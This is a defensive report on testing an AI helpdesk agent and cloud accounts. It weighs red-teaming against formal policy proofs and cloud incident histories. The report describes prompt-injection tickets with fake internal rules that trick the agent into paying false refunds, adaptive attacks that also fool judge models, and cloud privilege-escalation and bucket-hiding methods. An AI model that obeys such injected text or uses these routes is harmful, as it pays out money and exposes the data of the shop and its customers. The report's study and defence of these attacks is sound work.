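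More recent browser results are much better. According to The Decoder, Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat puts the attack success rate for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at about 31% in the browser before safeguards. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The rate for the older Opus 4.6 was zero, but the two results may come from different attacks, so they don't show that the newer model is weaker.

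TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained as an attacker. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, 3.77% succeeded. The indirect rate matters more for most agents, because they spend much of their time reading other people's text. Google's system card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates, according to VentureBeat. In the outside test of very strong attacks on Opus 4.5, attacks on rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time.

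These figures date quickly. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the model's system card, notes that the card has its own section on prompt injection. The helpdesk agent's owners can use such figures to choose a language model, but they still have to test their own agent because its instructions, tools and tickets differ from those in any developer's test.

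### When the reply and the effect differ

Many red-teaming tools were built for chatbots, where the harm is in the text itself. One of the best known is PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source Python Risk Identification Toolkit. It sends prompts to a language model, continues the conversation if the first prompt fails, and scores and stores the replies.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) that PyRIT handles the conversation well and can run automatically whenever developers change their software, but can't observe the agent's tool calls. In the Alliance's test plan for tool misuse, a language model reads each reply and decides whether it amounts to a refusal. The plan's sample results sheet lists 19 refusals and one unclear reply to 20 harmful requests. Even if a real test produced these numbers, they would show only what the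 agent wrote, not which tools it called.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of an agent that replies that it will disable a firewall. PyRIT can score that reply, but can't tell whether the agent sent any command to the firewall. The error can also go the other way, as it might with the helpdesk agent:

| The agent's reply | Payment record | Test of replies | Test of effects |
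|---|---|---|---|
| refuses the refund | no payment | pass | pass |
| refuses the refund | payment made | pass | fail |
| promises the refund | no payment | fail | pass |
| promises the refund | payment made | fail | fail |

The second row is the dangerous one. Attackers in Gray Swan's competition had to produce something close to it in most scenarios, with a harmful action accompanied by a reply that looked normal. The third row is a false alarm as far as money is concerned, though it could still matter to a customer who has a written promise.

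The Alliance recommends recording the agent's tool calls and comparing them with its replies. The entry in the payment system is still the most reliable evidence of a refund. Nasr and colleagues give another reason not to rely on a language model as the judge: an attack can fool the judge as well as the agent. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### What attacks can reveal

One permission can cover very different actions, as with the email-reading agent mentioned earlier. CAISI's red-team tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger, sending a stranger a login code, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet that day. Success rates varied widely between tasks, and the damage would vary too. Only running the agent shows which of its permitted actions an outsider can get it to take.

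An attack can also expose behaviour that a tool's description leaves out. Suppose the parcel tool does keep public copies of its queries. The shop's red team could add a made-up customer with a unique name to the test data, ask the agent to look up that customer's parcel, and then search for the name outside the shop's systems. If the name turns up, the tool has leaked it. This works only if the team looks in the right place, and a leak to a private server would be harder to notice.

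Policy analysis also misses credentials stored in files. The helpdesk role may read every ticket, and the formula for its access treats all tickets alike. Suppose an employee once pasted a database password into a ticket. The snapshot contains the policy on the tickets but not their text, so the calculated reach set leaves out whatever the password opens. A running agent that searches old tickets for help with a failed lookup might find the password and try it. The engineers could also scan files for passwords and add the results to the reach set, which would be a better way to find every copy. The red-team attack tests whether the agent recognises the password as useful and uses it, which a scan can't do.

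### What attacks tend to miss

Red-teaming covers only the situations the team sets up. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues studied, each attacker controlled one fixed piece of text and the agent had one turn to respond, so an attack that needs two separate interactions would not have appeared. With the helpdesk agent, one ticket might plant a false statement in the agent's notes, and a second ticket a week later might rely on it. Other failures might depend on an outage at the parcel carrier or on a tool that returns an unusual error. A team can test any of these if it thinks of them, but there are far more combinations than it could run.

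Red-teaming can also miss a route because nobody tries it. A red team that knew only about tickets and refunds would have had no reason to mention the reporting function, through which the helpdesk agent could reach the customer database before the repair. Competition participants had an easier task because the organisers told them which harmful action to aim for. The calculation found the route through the reporting function in three rounds without anyone suspecting it.

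Even a team that tried the route might have found nothing, because the language model might have refused to change the function's code or failed to write code that worked. The permission to change it would have remained, so a better attack or a different language model could still have succeeded. Nasr and colleagues write that a good evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much we can learn from such a failure depends partly on how many attempts were made and who made them.

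### The helpdesk agent pays a false claim

The shop's red team works on a copy of the system, with invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money. The harmful outcome it tries to cause is a refund for a parcel that arrived safely. The team can write tickets, as any customer can, but can't change the agent's instructions or tools.

The red team starts with honest tickets to see how the agent normally behaves, then writes false ones. Some contain only a false report of a missing parcel. Others include text that looks like one of the shop's internal rules or presents the refund as a step the agent must complete before it can answer. The team runs each ticket several times, checks the payment record after every run, and rewrites the tickets that came closest to getting a refund.

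Suppose 300 attempts produce six false refunds, a rate of 2%. Even that low rate matters, because customers can send tickets for free. If the rate held and each refund were worth $50, a customer could get about $1,000 from a thousand tickets. The earlier access analysis wouldn't have flagged any of these payments, because the helpdesk agent is allowed to use the refund tool, each amount is within the limit, and no rule depends on whether the parcel arrived.

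The team should look separately at the refunds that came from plain lies, because these may not involve prompt injection. A human clerk might also believe a customer who reports a missing parcel. The team should find out whether the agent checked the carrier's delivery record before paying. If it saw that the parcel had arrived and paid anyway, it relied on the ticket's text despite the evidence. If it never checked, the shop has a gap in its procedure that a more resistant language model wouldn't necessarily close.

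The engineers can fix both cases by making the refund tool itself look up the order and pay only if the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, the carrier lists it as lost, and nobody has refunded it before. This check is ordinary code, so the wording of a ticket can't change its result. The limit on total refunds would still be useful in case the carrier's records are wrong.

The red team then replays the six successful tickets, which should now all fail. That only tests the old attacks, so the team also has to write new ones aimed at the check itself. For example, a customer might try to get the agent to change an order's delivery address or owner before asking for the refund. The team should also rerun the honest tickets, since a tool that refuses every refund would pass all the attack tests.

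## How much does a proof, or a clean red-team result, establish?

Suppose the red team sends 300 new false tickets to the repaired helpdesk agent and doesn't get a single refund. That result is reassuring, and so is the earlier proof that no requests inside the account lead from the helpdesk role to the customer database. The proof covers every request the agent could send, but it applies to a mathematical description of the account. The red team attacked the working software, but with only 300 tickets.

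### Four conditions on a proof

The proof applies to the shop's real account if four conditions hold:

- The formal model matches the real system. If AWS combines two policies differently from the formulas, it may allow a request that the solver ruled out.
- The snapshot is complete. The shop's snapshot doesn't show what the parcel carrier's token permits, so the proof doesn't cover any customer records that the carrier holds.
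- The snapshot is still current. If an engineer restores the old permission tomorrow, the route through the reporting function opens again.
- The engineers asked the right question. Their first proof, that the helpdesk role can't read the customer table itself, was correct but didn't cover the route through the function.

The shop can keep the analysis up to date by listing everything that affects access and repeating the analysis after every change. Short gaps will remain. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues mention in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that a policy change can take seconds to spread through AWS. During that time, some servers may still allow access that the engineers have just removed.

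If a specification omits a requirement, the omission is hard to notice because the proof can still succeed. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. One of them, IronFleet, contained code to make each request take effect only once, even if the network delivered it twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification never required the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that the property they had proved, as they understood it, didn't include the feature. Their reading may be fair, but without the feature, a payment program that relied on it could charge somebody twice.

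Fonseca and colleagues recommend catching such gaps by breaking a program on purpose and confirming that verification then fails. The shop's engineers can do this with little effort by putting the old permission back in a copy of the snapshot and running the analysis again. If the analysis doesn't report the route to the database, something is wrong with the question, the rules or the tool. IronFleet's build tool, for example, reported that any program had passed when the underlying prover crashed, because it stopped reading the output before the crash message.

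The study found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and the other 11 were in the "shim", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Through one of the shim bugs, a client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of the item it requested, and the server would run the second command. An agent's harness is much like a shim, since it often has no proof and passes on text that strangers wrote.

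The proofs held up well for the parts they covered. In more than eight months of work, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules the servers use to agree with each other, despite looking for them specifically. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users.

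### Checking the formal model against the real system

Engineers usually check a formal model by giving it and the real system the same input and comparing the results. They call this differential testing, or conformance testing when one of the two serves as the standard.

Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021), in *Metha*, tested three tools that work out from configuration files how a network will route its traffic. Their program generated router configurations, ran each one both in the tool and on real router software, and compared the routing tables. It found 62 bugs, 59 of which the tools' developers confirmed. Ten of the 62 caused a crash, and the rest produced a wrong result without any warning.

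In one example, a network has a critical zone that no other zone should be able to contact. Routers in the other zones are supposed to filter out such traffic, but somebody forgot the filter in zone 10. Zone 10's router also has a line left over from an earlier configuration. Batfish, a widely used analysis tool, wrongly calculated that this line would make the router drop the traffic, so it reported that the critical zone was isolated when zone 10 could reach it. Developers have had years to fix this particular bug, but any tool with a mistake in its formal model can likewise report that an open route is closed.

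The number of bugs found depended heavily on the test inputs. With 1,794 tests each, purely random configurations exposed 3 bugs in Batfish, while Metha's configurations exposed 20. Random configurations often refer to things that don't exist, so the routers have little to compute. Birkner and colleagues made sure that Metha's configurations were meaningful and that the tests covered every pair of features.

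Barnett and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tested their formal model of how AWS combines policies. They generated every combination of policy types and outcomes rather than writing policies at random. Each policy could allow the request, explicitly deny it or not apply, which gave about 1,500 test cases. The formal model and AWS's authorization engine agreed on all of them.

They also ran the tests on a third program, which they had written from AWS's public documentation. It missed two edge cases, and AWS has since changed the documentation. One case involved a policy element that covers everyone except certain named principals. The program missed how this element behaves when a user or role also has a permissions boundary, which caps what its other policies can grant. The documentation now warns customers not to use the element in a "deny" together with a boundary. An analyst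 who had built a formal model from the documentation alone could have made the same two mistakes.

The 1,500 cases cover how policies combine, but not the many ways to write a single policy. For those, Barnett and colleagues rely on Zelkova, which AWS has used and tested for years. Single policies have many edge cases, as AWS found when it replaced the authorization engine.

Chakarov and colleagues describe a project in which a team wrote a new engine together with a machine-checked proof that its code matches a formal specification. The team had to work out the specification from the old engine's code and documents, so the proof couldn't show that the specification was right. Random tests of an early version found 13 differences from the old engine. Later the team ran both engines on live traffic and found 7 more differences, all of which came from the specification and none from the tools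 or proofs.

In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates because it thought nobody needed that precision when policy changes take seconds to spread. The old engine kept the milliseconds and sometimes reached a different decision. Other differences involved unusual text patterns. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, and AWS switched over in 2024. The agreement shows that the two engines behave alike, but it would not reveal any mistakes they share.

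#### Proofs and random tests on the same product

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports how many bugs proof and testing each found in Cedar, AWS's policy language for applications. The team wrote a formal model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, for example that a matching "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit". Customers use a separate program written in Rust, which the proofs don't cover directly. The team therefore generates millions of policies and requests every day and checks that the program gives the same results as the model.

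Work on the proofs uncovered 4 bugs, and random testing uncovered 21. Ten of the 21 were disagreements between the formal model and the Rust program, including one where the model was wrong because it rejected a valid abbreviation in a network address. The other 11 came from testing the Rust program on its own, for instance by printing a policy, reading it back in and checking that it hadn't changed.

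These totals are a poor way to compare testing with proof, because the Rust program is about nine times as long as the formal model and includes parts, such as the code that reads policies, that have no formal model. One of the 4 bugs was an endless loop in the component that checks policies for errors. Random tests never triggered it because the inputs that cause it are extremely rare. The tests also missed at least eight other bugs, mostly because they never produced malformed input or never called the faulty function. One of these bugs affected the operation that tests whether a user belongs to a group, which many access decisions depend on.

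Analyzing Cedar policies also requires translating them into formulas for a solver. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) proved on paper that this translation covers every request that the policies allow and no others. A computer-checked version of the proof was still in progress.

### What 300 clean attempts allow

Surgeons also have to interpret a run of results without a failure. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them that a complication they have never seen in n operations may still have a rate as high as 3/n. This approximation is good when n is above 30.

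The derivation is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) ≈ -3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 - p) ≈ -p when p is small)
```

For the shop's 300 clean attempts, the bound is 1%. If false tickets succeeded 1% of the time, the red team would have had about a 5% chance of seeing 300 failures in a row, and a smaller chance at any higher rate. The true rate may be far lower than 1%, or zero, but 300 attempts can't show that.

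A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The same calculation for other numbers of clean attempts gives:

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

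To conclude that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, the red team would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. An automated attacker could make that many, but each attempt would have to be as good as a real attacker's.

Even AWS's 10¹⁵ matching requests don't rule out an occasional differing decision. The engine handles about a billion requests per second, so it receives that many in roughly 12 days. If the sample had been random, the rule of three would still allow up to about three differing decisions every 12 days. An attacker would also look for requests that ordinary customers never send, which are rare in live traffic.

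### Why adaptive attackers break the rule

The 3/n rule assumes that the attempts are independent and that future attempts will be like the ones in the test. If the red team wrote only 30 tickets and ran each ten times, its 300 attempts might provide little more evidence than 30 independent attempts. In the worst case, where rerunning a ticket always gives the same result, the bound rises from 1% to 10%.

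Random tests of ordinary software can be repetitive too. Disselkoen and colleagues found that in a typical run of one of their generators, 35.5% of the policy conditions it produced were just "true" or "false", so those policies tested very little. They added another generator that reduced the share to 9.7%.

Attackers who learn from each attempt are a bigger problem. Suppose a false ticket works only if it gets three details right: the wording of a fake rule, its position in the ticket and the reason for the refund. Each guess at a detail has a one in ten chance of being right. If the red team writes every ticket from scratch, one in a thousand succeeds, and the team has a 74% chance of finding nothing in 300 attempts. An attacker who can tell from the agent's replies when a detail is right can settle one detail at a time. This takes about 30 tries on average and has a 99.8% chance of succeeding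 within 100.

The red team's bound of 1% was correct for tickets written from scratch, whose true success rate was 0.1%. But the 63% calculated from that bound is far too low for an attacker who learns from earlier tries, because that attacker's chance of success rises as the tries continue.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests web-browsing agents against non-adaptive and adaptive attackers. A non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up and landing page for each attack. An adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, and sees either the defence's responses or what the agent wrote and did. Under the rule, those ten rounds are closer to one attempt than to ten. The benchmark also includes attackers who perfect a page on a different agent and then use it on the target without practising on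 it, so the shop would see only the finished attack.

The gap Nasr and colleagues measured between fixed and adaptive attacks on Spotlighting also appeared with Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Human participants produced 178 successful attacks on it. Running the fixed attacks thousands more times would only have given a more precise estimate of their low success rate.

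The rule works better if the red team counts whole campaigns instead of single tickets. Suppose 30 skilled people each spend a day on the helpdesk agent, working separately and adapting their tickets as they go, and none of them gets a refund. The upper bound on the chance that someone of similar skill gets a refund in a day is then about 10%. That bound is much looser than 1%, but it applies to the attacker the shop is worried about. It still doesn't cover someone with more skill, more time or an unpublished technique.

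### What each result justifies

A successful attack needs no such arithmetic, because one false refund proves that a route exists, however many other tickets failed. The team only has to confirm that the test copy has the same settings as the real system. But one success is weak evidence of how often the attack will work, because a lucky run looks the same as a reliable method until the team repeats it.

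When a static analysis finds a route, engineers can rule out a false alarm by replaying the steps in a test account, as Shevrin and Margalit did. A successful replay confirms that AWS permits the route, but not that the language model would take it.

A proof and a clean red-team result differ most in how the shop can strengthen them. More failed attacks slowly lower the upper bound on the attack success rate, but only for attacks of the same kind. A proof depends on conditions about the account and the tools, which the engineers can check without guessing what an attacker will write. If those conditions hold, the proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of. But it covers only what the agent can access, so it doesn't rule out misuse of the refund tool, which the agent is supposed to use.

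| Result | What the shop may believe | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis finds a route | The policies permit these steps, unless a simplification in the formal model caused a false alarm | Whether the agent would take the route, and how often |
| Static analysis proves there is no route | No sequence of requests reaches the target, whatever the language model outputs, provided that all four conditions hold | Harm through access the agent is meant to have, and anything outside the snapshot |
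| A red-team attack succeeds | The route exists in the tested system, and the agent can be made to take it | How often it works, and whether there are other routes |
| n independent red-team attempts all fail | Attacks like these succeed at a rate of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence | Whether a route exists, and what a better or adaptive attacker could do |

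## What has each method caught and missed in cloud security?

Engineers have checked and attacked cloud accounts for much longer than they have run AI agents, so cloud security has a longer record of what each method finds. The early record is mostly about storage buckets that anyone on the internet could read.

### Public buckets

Fortune (2018) recounts two cases. The consulting firm Accenture exposed more than 137 gigabytes of data on Amazon's storage service, S3, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords. Spyfone, which sells surveillance software to parents, left several terabytes of photos from monitored phones in a public bucket. Outside researchers found both exposures. A program could have found them too, because the settings that make a bucket public are all in the customer's account.

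AWS started with warnings, which help only if someone sees them and acts. In November 2017 it put an orange label on public buckets in its control panel and moved them to the top of the list. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concluded that none of this seemed to work. The Spyfone leak came to light nine months after the change.

A year after the labels, AWS added a feature that can block public access, announced in *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*. Two of its four settings reject any new policy or access control list (an older way of sharing files) that would make a bucket public. The other two stop existing ones from giving the public access. The feature uses Zelkova, the solver-based tool that compares policies, to determine whether a policy is public.

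*Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can work at S3's scale, where a solver would be too slow to examine every request. The program it describes first reduces a policy to the part that concerns untrusted access. That part is usually simple enough to settle from its text, and the program uses the solver only when it isn't. The program was already analysing millions of policies a day.

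AWS gives an example of a mistake that formal verification catches. A customer wants to keep one principal out of a bucket and writes a statement that allows access to everyone except that principal. The statement looks like a restriction, but its formula is true for everyone else on the internet. The customer should have written a "deny" for that principal.

AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* explains how the check defines "public". S3 treats a bucket policy as public unless it grants access only to fixed values, such as a particular account or private network. A policy that admits any network matching `vpc-*` is therefore public, unlike one that admits only `vpc-91237329`. For ordinary internet addresses, any range broader than a /8 (about 16.8 million addresses) counts as public.

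False alarms also matter in a blocking tool, because they lock people out. If the solver runs out of time, AWS treats the bucket as public, and legitimate users can lose access even though nobody has changed the policy. AWS found that a newer version of the solver was slower on many easy questions, so it kept the old one running alongside it.

Since April 2023, AWS has turned the block on by default for all new buckets. The 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that it covered 79% of buckets, up from 73% a year earlier. The share of buckets that were effectively public hardly changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. Some of these are public on purpose, for example to host a website, and the new default didn't apply to older buckets. The figures measure how widely customers use the block, but not how many leaks it has prevented.

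The block also covers only public access, so it doesn't stop a role in the customer's own account from reading too much. The guide tells customers to inspect their roles' policies separately. It also warns that if a customer sets the block on a single bucket, someone with permission to change that bucket's policy may be able to add a statement that lets them turn the block off. Setting the block for the whole account prevents this.

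AWS checks its own services more broadly before it launches them. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that builds a graph of resources and uses Zelkova to work out which ones can access which. In the paper's example, one role can take on a second, the second can take on a third, and the third can attach policies to the first, so the first role can give itself any permission. The tool can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. The teams that built the services dismissed 7% of its findings, mostly because another control already dealt with the problem, and 0.1% of all findings were wrong.

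These are false-alarm rates. Measuring misses would require a list of the problems that were present. Researchers have compiled such lists for privilege escalation.

### Escalation paths that no tool knew about

In 2018 Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs, a security testing firm, documented 21 ways to get from a weak AWS account to full administrator access. By 2021, a researcher at another testing firm had extended the list to 31 and built a deliberately vulnerable account for trying them out. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* reports how four open-source tools did on it:

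| Tool | Paths found, out of 31 | Follows several steps | Applies a "deny" from a second policy | Evaluates conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 22 | yes | yes | no |
| Pacu | 21 | no | yes | no |
| Cloudsplaining | 19 | no | no | no |
| AWSPX | 14 | yes | no | no |

The scores are for each path in its simplest form, with a single policy and everything the attack needs already in place. Real accounts are more complicated. Cloudsplaining read one policy at a time, so it would miss a principal whose necessary permissions were split between two policies. AWSPX ignored "deny" statements, which leads to false alarms.

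None of the tools evaluated conditions when searching for escalation paths. In the test account, one role can use a dangerous permission only with credentials issued after 1 January 2020, and another only with credentials issued before that date. By 2021 the first condition was always true and the second always false. A tool that ignores conditions gives the same answer for both roles, so it must be wrong about one of them.

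Bishop Fox considers conditions the hardest part for any tool outside AWS, because such a tool often lacks details like the caller's network address. Zelkova doesn't need the address, so the gap was a limitation of these four tools, not of static analysis in general.

Together, the four tools found 28 of the 31 paths. In December 2025 the same researcher, by then at Datadog, published the Pathfinding.cloud catalogue. It contained 65 paths at the time, and 27 of them were missed by every open-source tool that Datadog Security Labs evaluated. The share of known paths that all the tools missed rose from about 10% to 42%, although the two comparisons may not have used the same tools.

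One path that PMapper misses goes through AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. It starts with PassRole, a permission to assign an existing role to a new resource. Someone with PassRole and three AgentCore permissions can create a code interpreter, a place where agents run code, and assign it a powerful role. They can then start a session and run code under that role. Older paths do the same with functions and virtual servers. PMapper doesn't detect the AgentCore path because its last release, in January 2022, came years before AgentCore.

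A tool like this can apply only the escalation rules that somebody has written into it. If the shop's engineers had left out their third rule, about running a changed function, the calculation for the helpdesk agent would have stopped after the first round and reported that the customer database was out of reach. A faster or more reliable solver wouldn't have helped, because every deduction would have been correct and the mistake would have been in the engineers' description of AWS.

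Datadog Security Labs says the tools fall behind because some projects are no longer maintained and the developers of others don't always hear about new research. AWS also keeps adding services. Nobody had documented the path that creates a set of "stacks" (groups of resources built from a template), even though the catalogue already had a nearly identical path that creates a single stack.

One remedy is to use a broader rule that doesn't mention particular services:

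```
actAs(Q)  if  actAs(P) and P may assign Q to a new resource
```

This rule would have covered the AgentCore path before anyone described it. It would also raise false alarms, for example when no service that P can use is allowed to run under Q. It wouldn't cover the helpdesk agent's route, which changes an existing function without assigning a role. An engineer who wants a proof that no route exists should probably accept the false alarms, but they would be a nuisance to a tester looking for a working attack.

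A later comparison shows how much such scores depend on the test. In *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), the developer of a scanner called cloud-audit ran it and four others on 57 paths. Cloud-audit scored highest, at 93%, and the lowest score was 7%, but 25 of the paths came from cloud-audit's own catalogue. Of the other 32, from Bishop Fox's test account, Prowler found 31, cloud-audit 28, Cloudsplaining 20 and PMapper 14.

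In 2021, PMapper had found 22 paths from a nearly identical set. It is unlikely to have got that much worse in two minor releases, so the difference probably comes from how the tests were set up or scored. The developer matched the tools' output to the paths partly by searching for names, and acknowledges that this introduces errors. Some of the misses are also deliberate. If a role can attach policies to a second role, cloud-audit flags this only if the first role can also assume the second.

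A company can test its scanner by planting a known flaw and checking that the scanner reports it, as Fonseca and colleagues recommend for proofs. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* offers more than 100 ready-made flaws for this purpose. Such a test can show that a scanner has the rules for known paths, but the list of known paths keeps growing. *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (Art, 2026) presented 17 new ones.

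### Checks that wrongly reported safety

Trusted Advisor, an AWS service that reviews customers' accounts, is supposed to warn them about public S3 buckets. In 2025 the security firm Fog Security found a way to hide a public bucket from it. Help Net Security's *AWS Trusted Advisor flaw allowed public S3 buckets to go unflagged* describes the method. Someone makes the bucket public and then adds a "deny" statement that prevents Trusted Advisor from reading its settings. Strangers can still read the files, but the customer gets no warning.

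To do this on purpose, an attacker must already be able to change the bucket's settings. They could then use it to copy data out unnoticed. A customer could also write the same combination of statements by accident.

Fog Security reported the problem in early May. According to SecurityWeek's *AWS Trusted Advisor Tricked Into Showing Unprotected S3 Buckets as Secure*, AWS released an incomplete fix later that month and a full one in late June. An AWS spokesperson said Trusted Advisor had wrongly listed the affected buckets as "ignored". According to AWS's documentation, Trusted Advisor now shows a red alert for any bucket whose policy it isn't allowed to check, as it does for a bucket that is open to the public.

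Trusted Advisor uses Zelkova, among other tools, but a solver can't analyse a policy it never receives. The service treated a missing answer as harmless, which is the same mistake as treating a solver's "unknown" as a pass. The logic itself was not at fault.

A check can also produce a correct result that misleads a customer. If a customer sets Access Analyzer's external findings to cover only access from outside the organisation, the findings omit every route between the organisation's accounts, however dangerous.

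Token Security's *AWS Security Tool That Accidentally Introduced a Security Risk* (2025) describes a route like this. AWS had published a tool for finding risky access between an organisation's accounts. It puts a "hub" role in one account and a "spoke" role in each of the others, and the hub role can take on all the spoke roles. In the setup guide, AWS told customers not to put the hub in the management account, which controls the whole organisation, but didn't say that the account they chose had to be just as secure.

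One customer chose its development account, which had weaker protection. An intruder there could have taken on the spoke roles in the production and management accounts and listed those accounts' roles, buckets and the names of their stored secrets. These permissions didn't reveal the secrets, but they would have helped the intruder plan a further attack. AWS corrected the guide in January 2025. The roles' trust policies, which state who may take on each role, showed the route, so a static analysis that covers routes between accounts could find it.

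Two correct tools may disagree about the same bucket. AWS's guide to blocking public access describes a policy that lets the public perform an action S3 doesn't support. Block Public Access counts the bucket as public in case S3 adds the action later, but Access Analyzer may not. Nobody can use that permission today, so both results are defensible, but a customer who sees only one won't know whether it accounts for actions S3 might add later.

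### What hands-on testing found

The escalation rules in static tools come largely from hands-on testing. Rhino Security Labs released a scanner together with its 21 escalation methods, and Cloudsplaining's *Privilege Escalation Findings* credits its write-ups to the same research. In 2019 Gerben Kleijn of Bishop Fox published instructions for carrying out each of the 21 by hand. Once a tester has found a method, a static tool can check for it in every account a company owns.

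Testers have also found flaws in the providers' own software. In August 2021 Wiz, a cloud security company, disclosed a flaw in Cosmos DB, Microsoft's database service for Azure customers. Wiz's researchers started in their own account with a notebook, a feature for running code on stored data. They broke out of the notebook's restrictions and obtained the keys to other customers' databases. Microsoft switched the feature off within two days of hearing about the flaw. Security researchers call this a cross-tenant flaw, because one customer (a tenant) can get into another's data.

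Wiz disclosed another in April 2022, in Azure's service for PostgreSQL databases. The service recognised one of its own internal accounts by the name on a digital certificate, but the pattern for that name ended in a wildcard. The researchers bought a certificate for a name that began correctly and ended in a domain they owned, and the service accepted it. Together with a second flaw, this let them read other customers' databases.

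No customer could have found either flaw by analysing policies, because the faulty code belonged to Microsoft and wasn't in any customer's snapshot. A customer with perfect policies was just as exposed as one with careless ones. Microsoft could have used static analysis on the certificate check. A solver would have found a name that matches the check's pattern but doesn't end in Microsoft's domain almost immediately, though someone at Microsoft would have had to think of running that query.

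Testers also look inside files. *Cloud Security Breaches and Vulnerabilities*, a review of 2021, reports that SEGA Europe left AWS credentials in a public bucket. The credentials gave access to dozens of other buckets. A policy check could have reported that the first bucket was public, but not that the credentials in it gave access to the others.

The main weakness of hands-on testing is that it covers little of a large organisation. The Bishop Fox researcher describes looking for the path of least resistance when a test has a set objective. A tester who has found one way to the objective has little reason to look for others. By contrast, Shevrin and Margalit's tool could search for routes in any of a large bank's accounts. Testers know their coverage is limited and often begin with a static tool. The same researcher always ran both PMapper and AWSPX on such jobs, so a route credited to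 a red team may have come from a static search.

### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 an intruder copied credit card application data that Capital One, a US bank, kept on AWS. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The FBI's criminal complaint against Paige Thompson, a software engineer, describes three commands. The first obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF stands for web application firewall). The second used that role to list the bank's more than 700 storage buckets. The third copied files from the buckets the role could read.

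The complaint says that a misconfigured firewall let the commands through, but doesn't explain exactly how. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that August, AWS wrote that it believed the attacker had used server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means getting a server to send a request on an outsider's behalf. A program on an AWS server can get credentials for the server's role from the metadata service, which has an internal address that outsiders can't contact directly. If AWS was right, the firewall server fetched its own credentials and sent them to the attacker, which makes it another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

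A policy check and a tester would each have seen different parts of this:

| Link in the attack | Policy check | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall server passes on an outsider's request to the metadata service | Can't see it, because it depends on the firewall software | Sends such a request and sees whether credentials come back |
| Whoever gets the credentials can act as the server's role | Can include it as a rule | Tries the credentials |
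| The role can list buckets and read customers' files | Can prove it from the policies | Confirms it for the files they try |
| The credentials work from outside the bank's network | Can show that no policy restricts the sender's address | Uses them from another network |

The third link mattered most for the size of the breach. AWS's letter said the role's permissions were probably broader than the bank had intended. A solver could have confirmed before the attack that the firewall role could read the application files. Knowing to ask about that role was harder, because few people would expect a firewall to read credit card applications. Asking which roles on internet-facing servers can read customer data would have found it. According to the complaint, Capital One said the role didn't normally list buckets, so comparing its permissions with its activity logs might also have raised doubts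 about its access.

Block Public Access would not have helped, because the requests came from a role in the bank's own account that had permission to read the buckets.

According to the complaint, many of the requests came through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, and a commercial service with a similar purpose. A policy that accepted the role's credentials only from the bank's own network would have refused those requests. Security teams call such a policy a data perimeter. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found some form of it in 55% of organisations that use AWS, up from 40% a year earlier. Most set it on individual buckets, and only 2.3% set it through AWS's older type of organisation-wide limit. A data perimeter does not stop an intruder who can run commands on the server itself, because those requests come from an accepted network.

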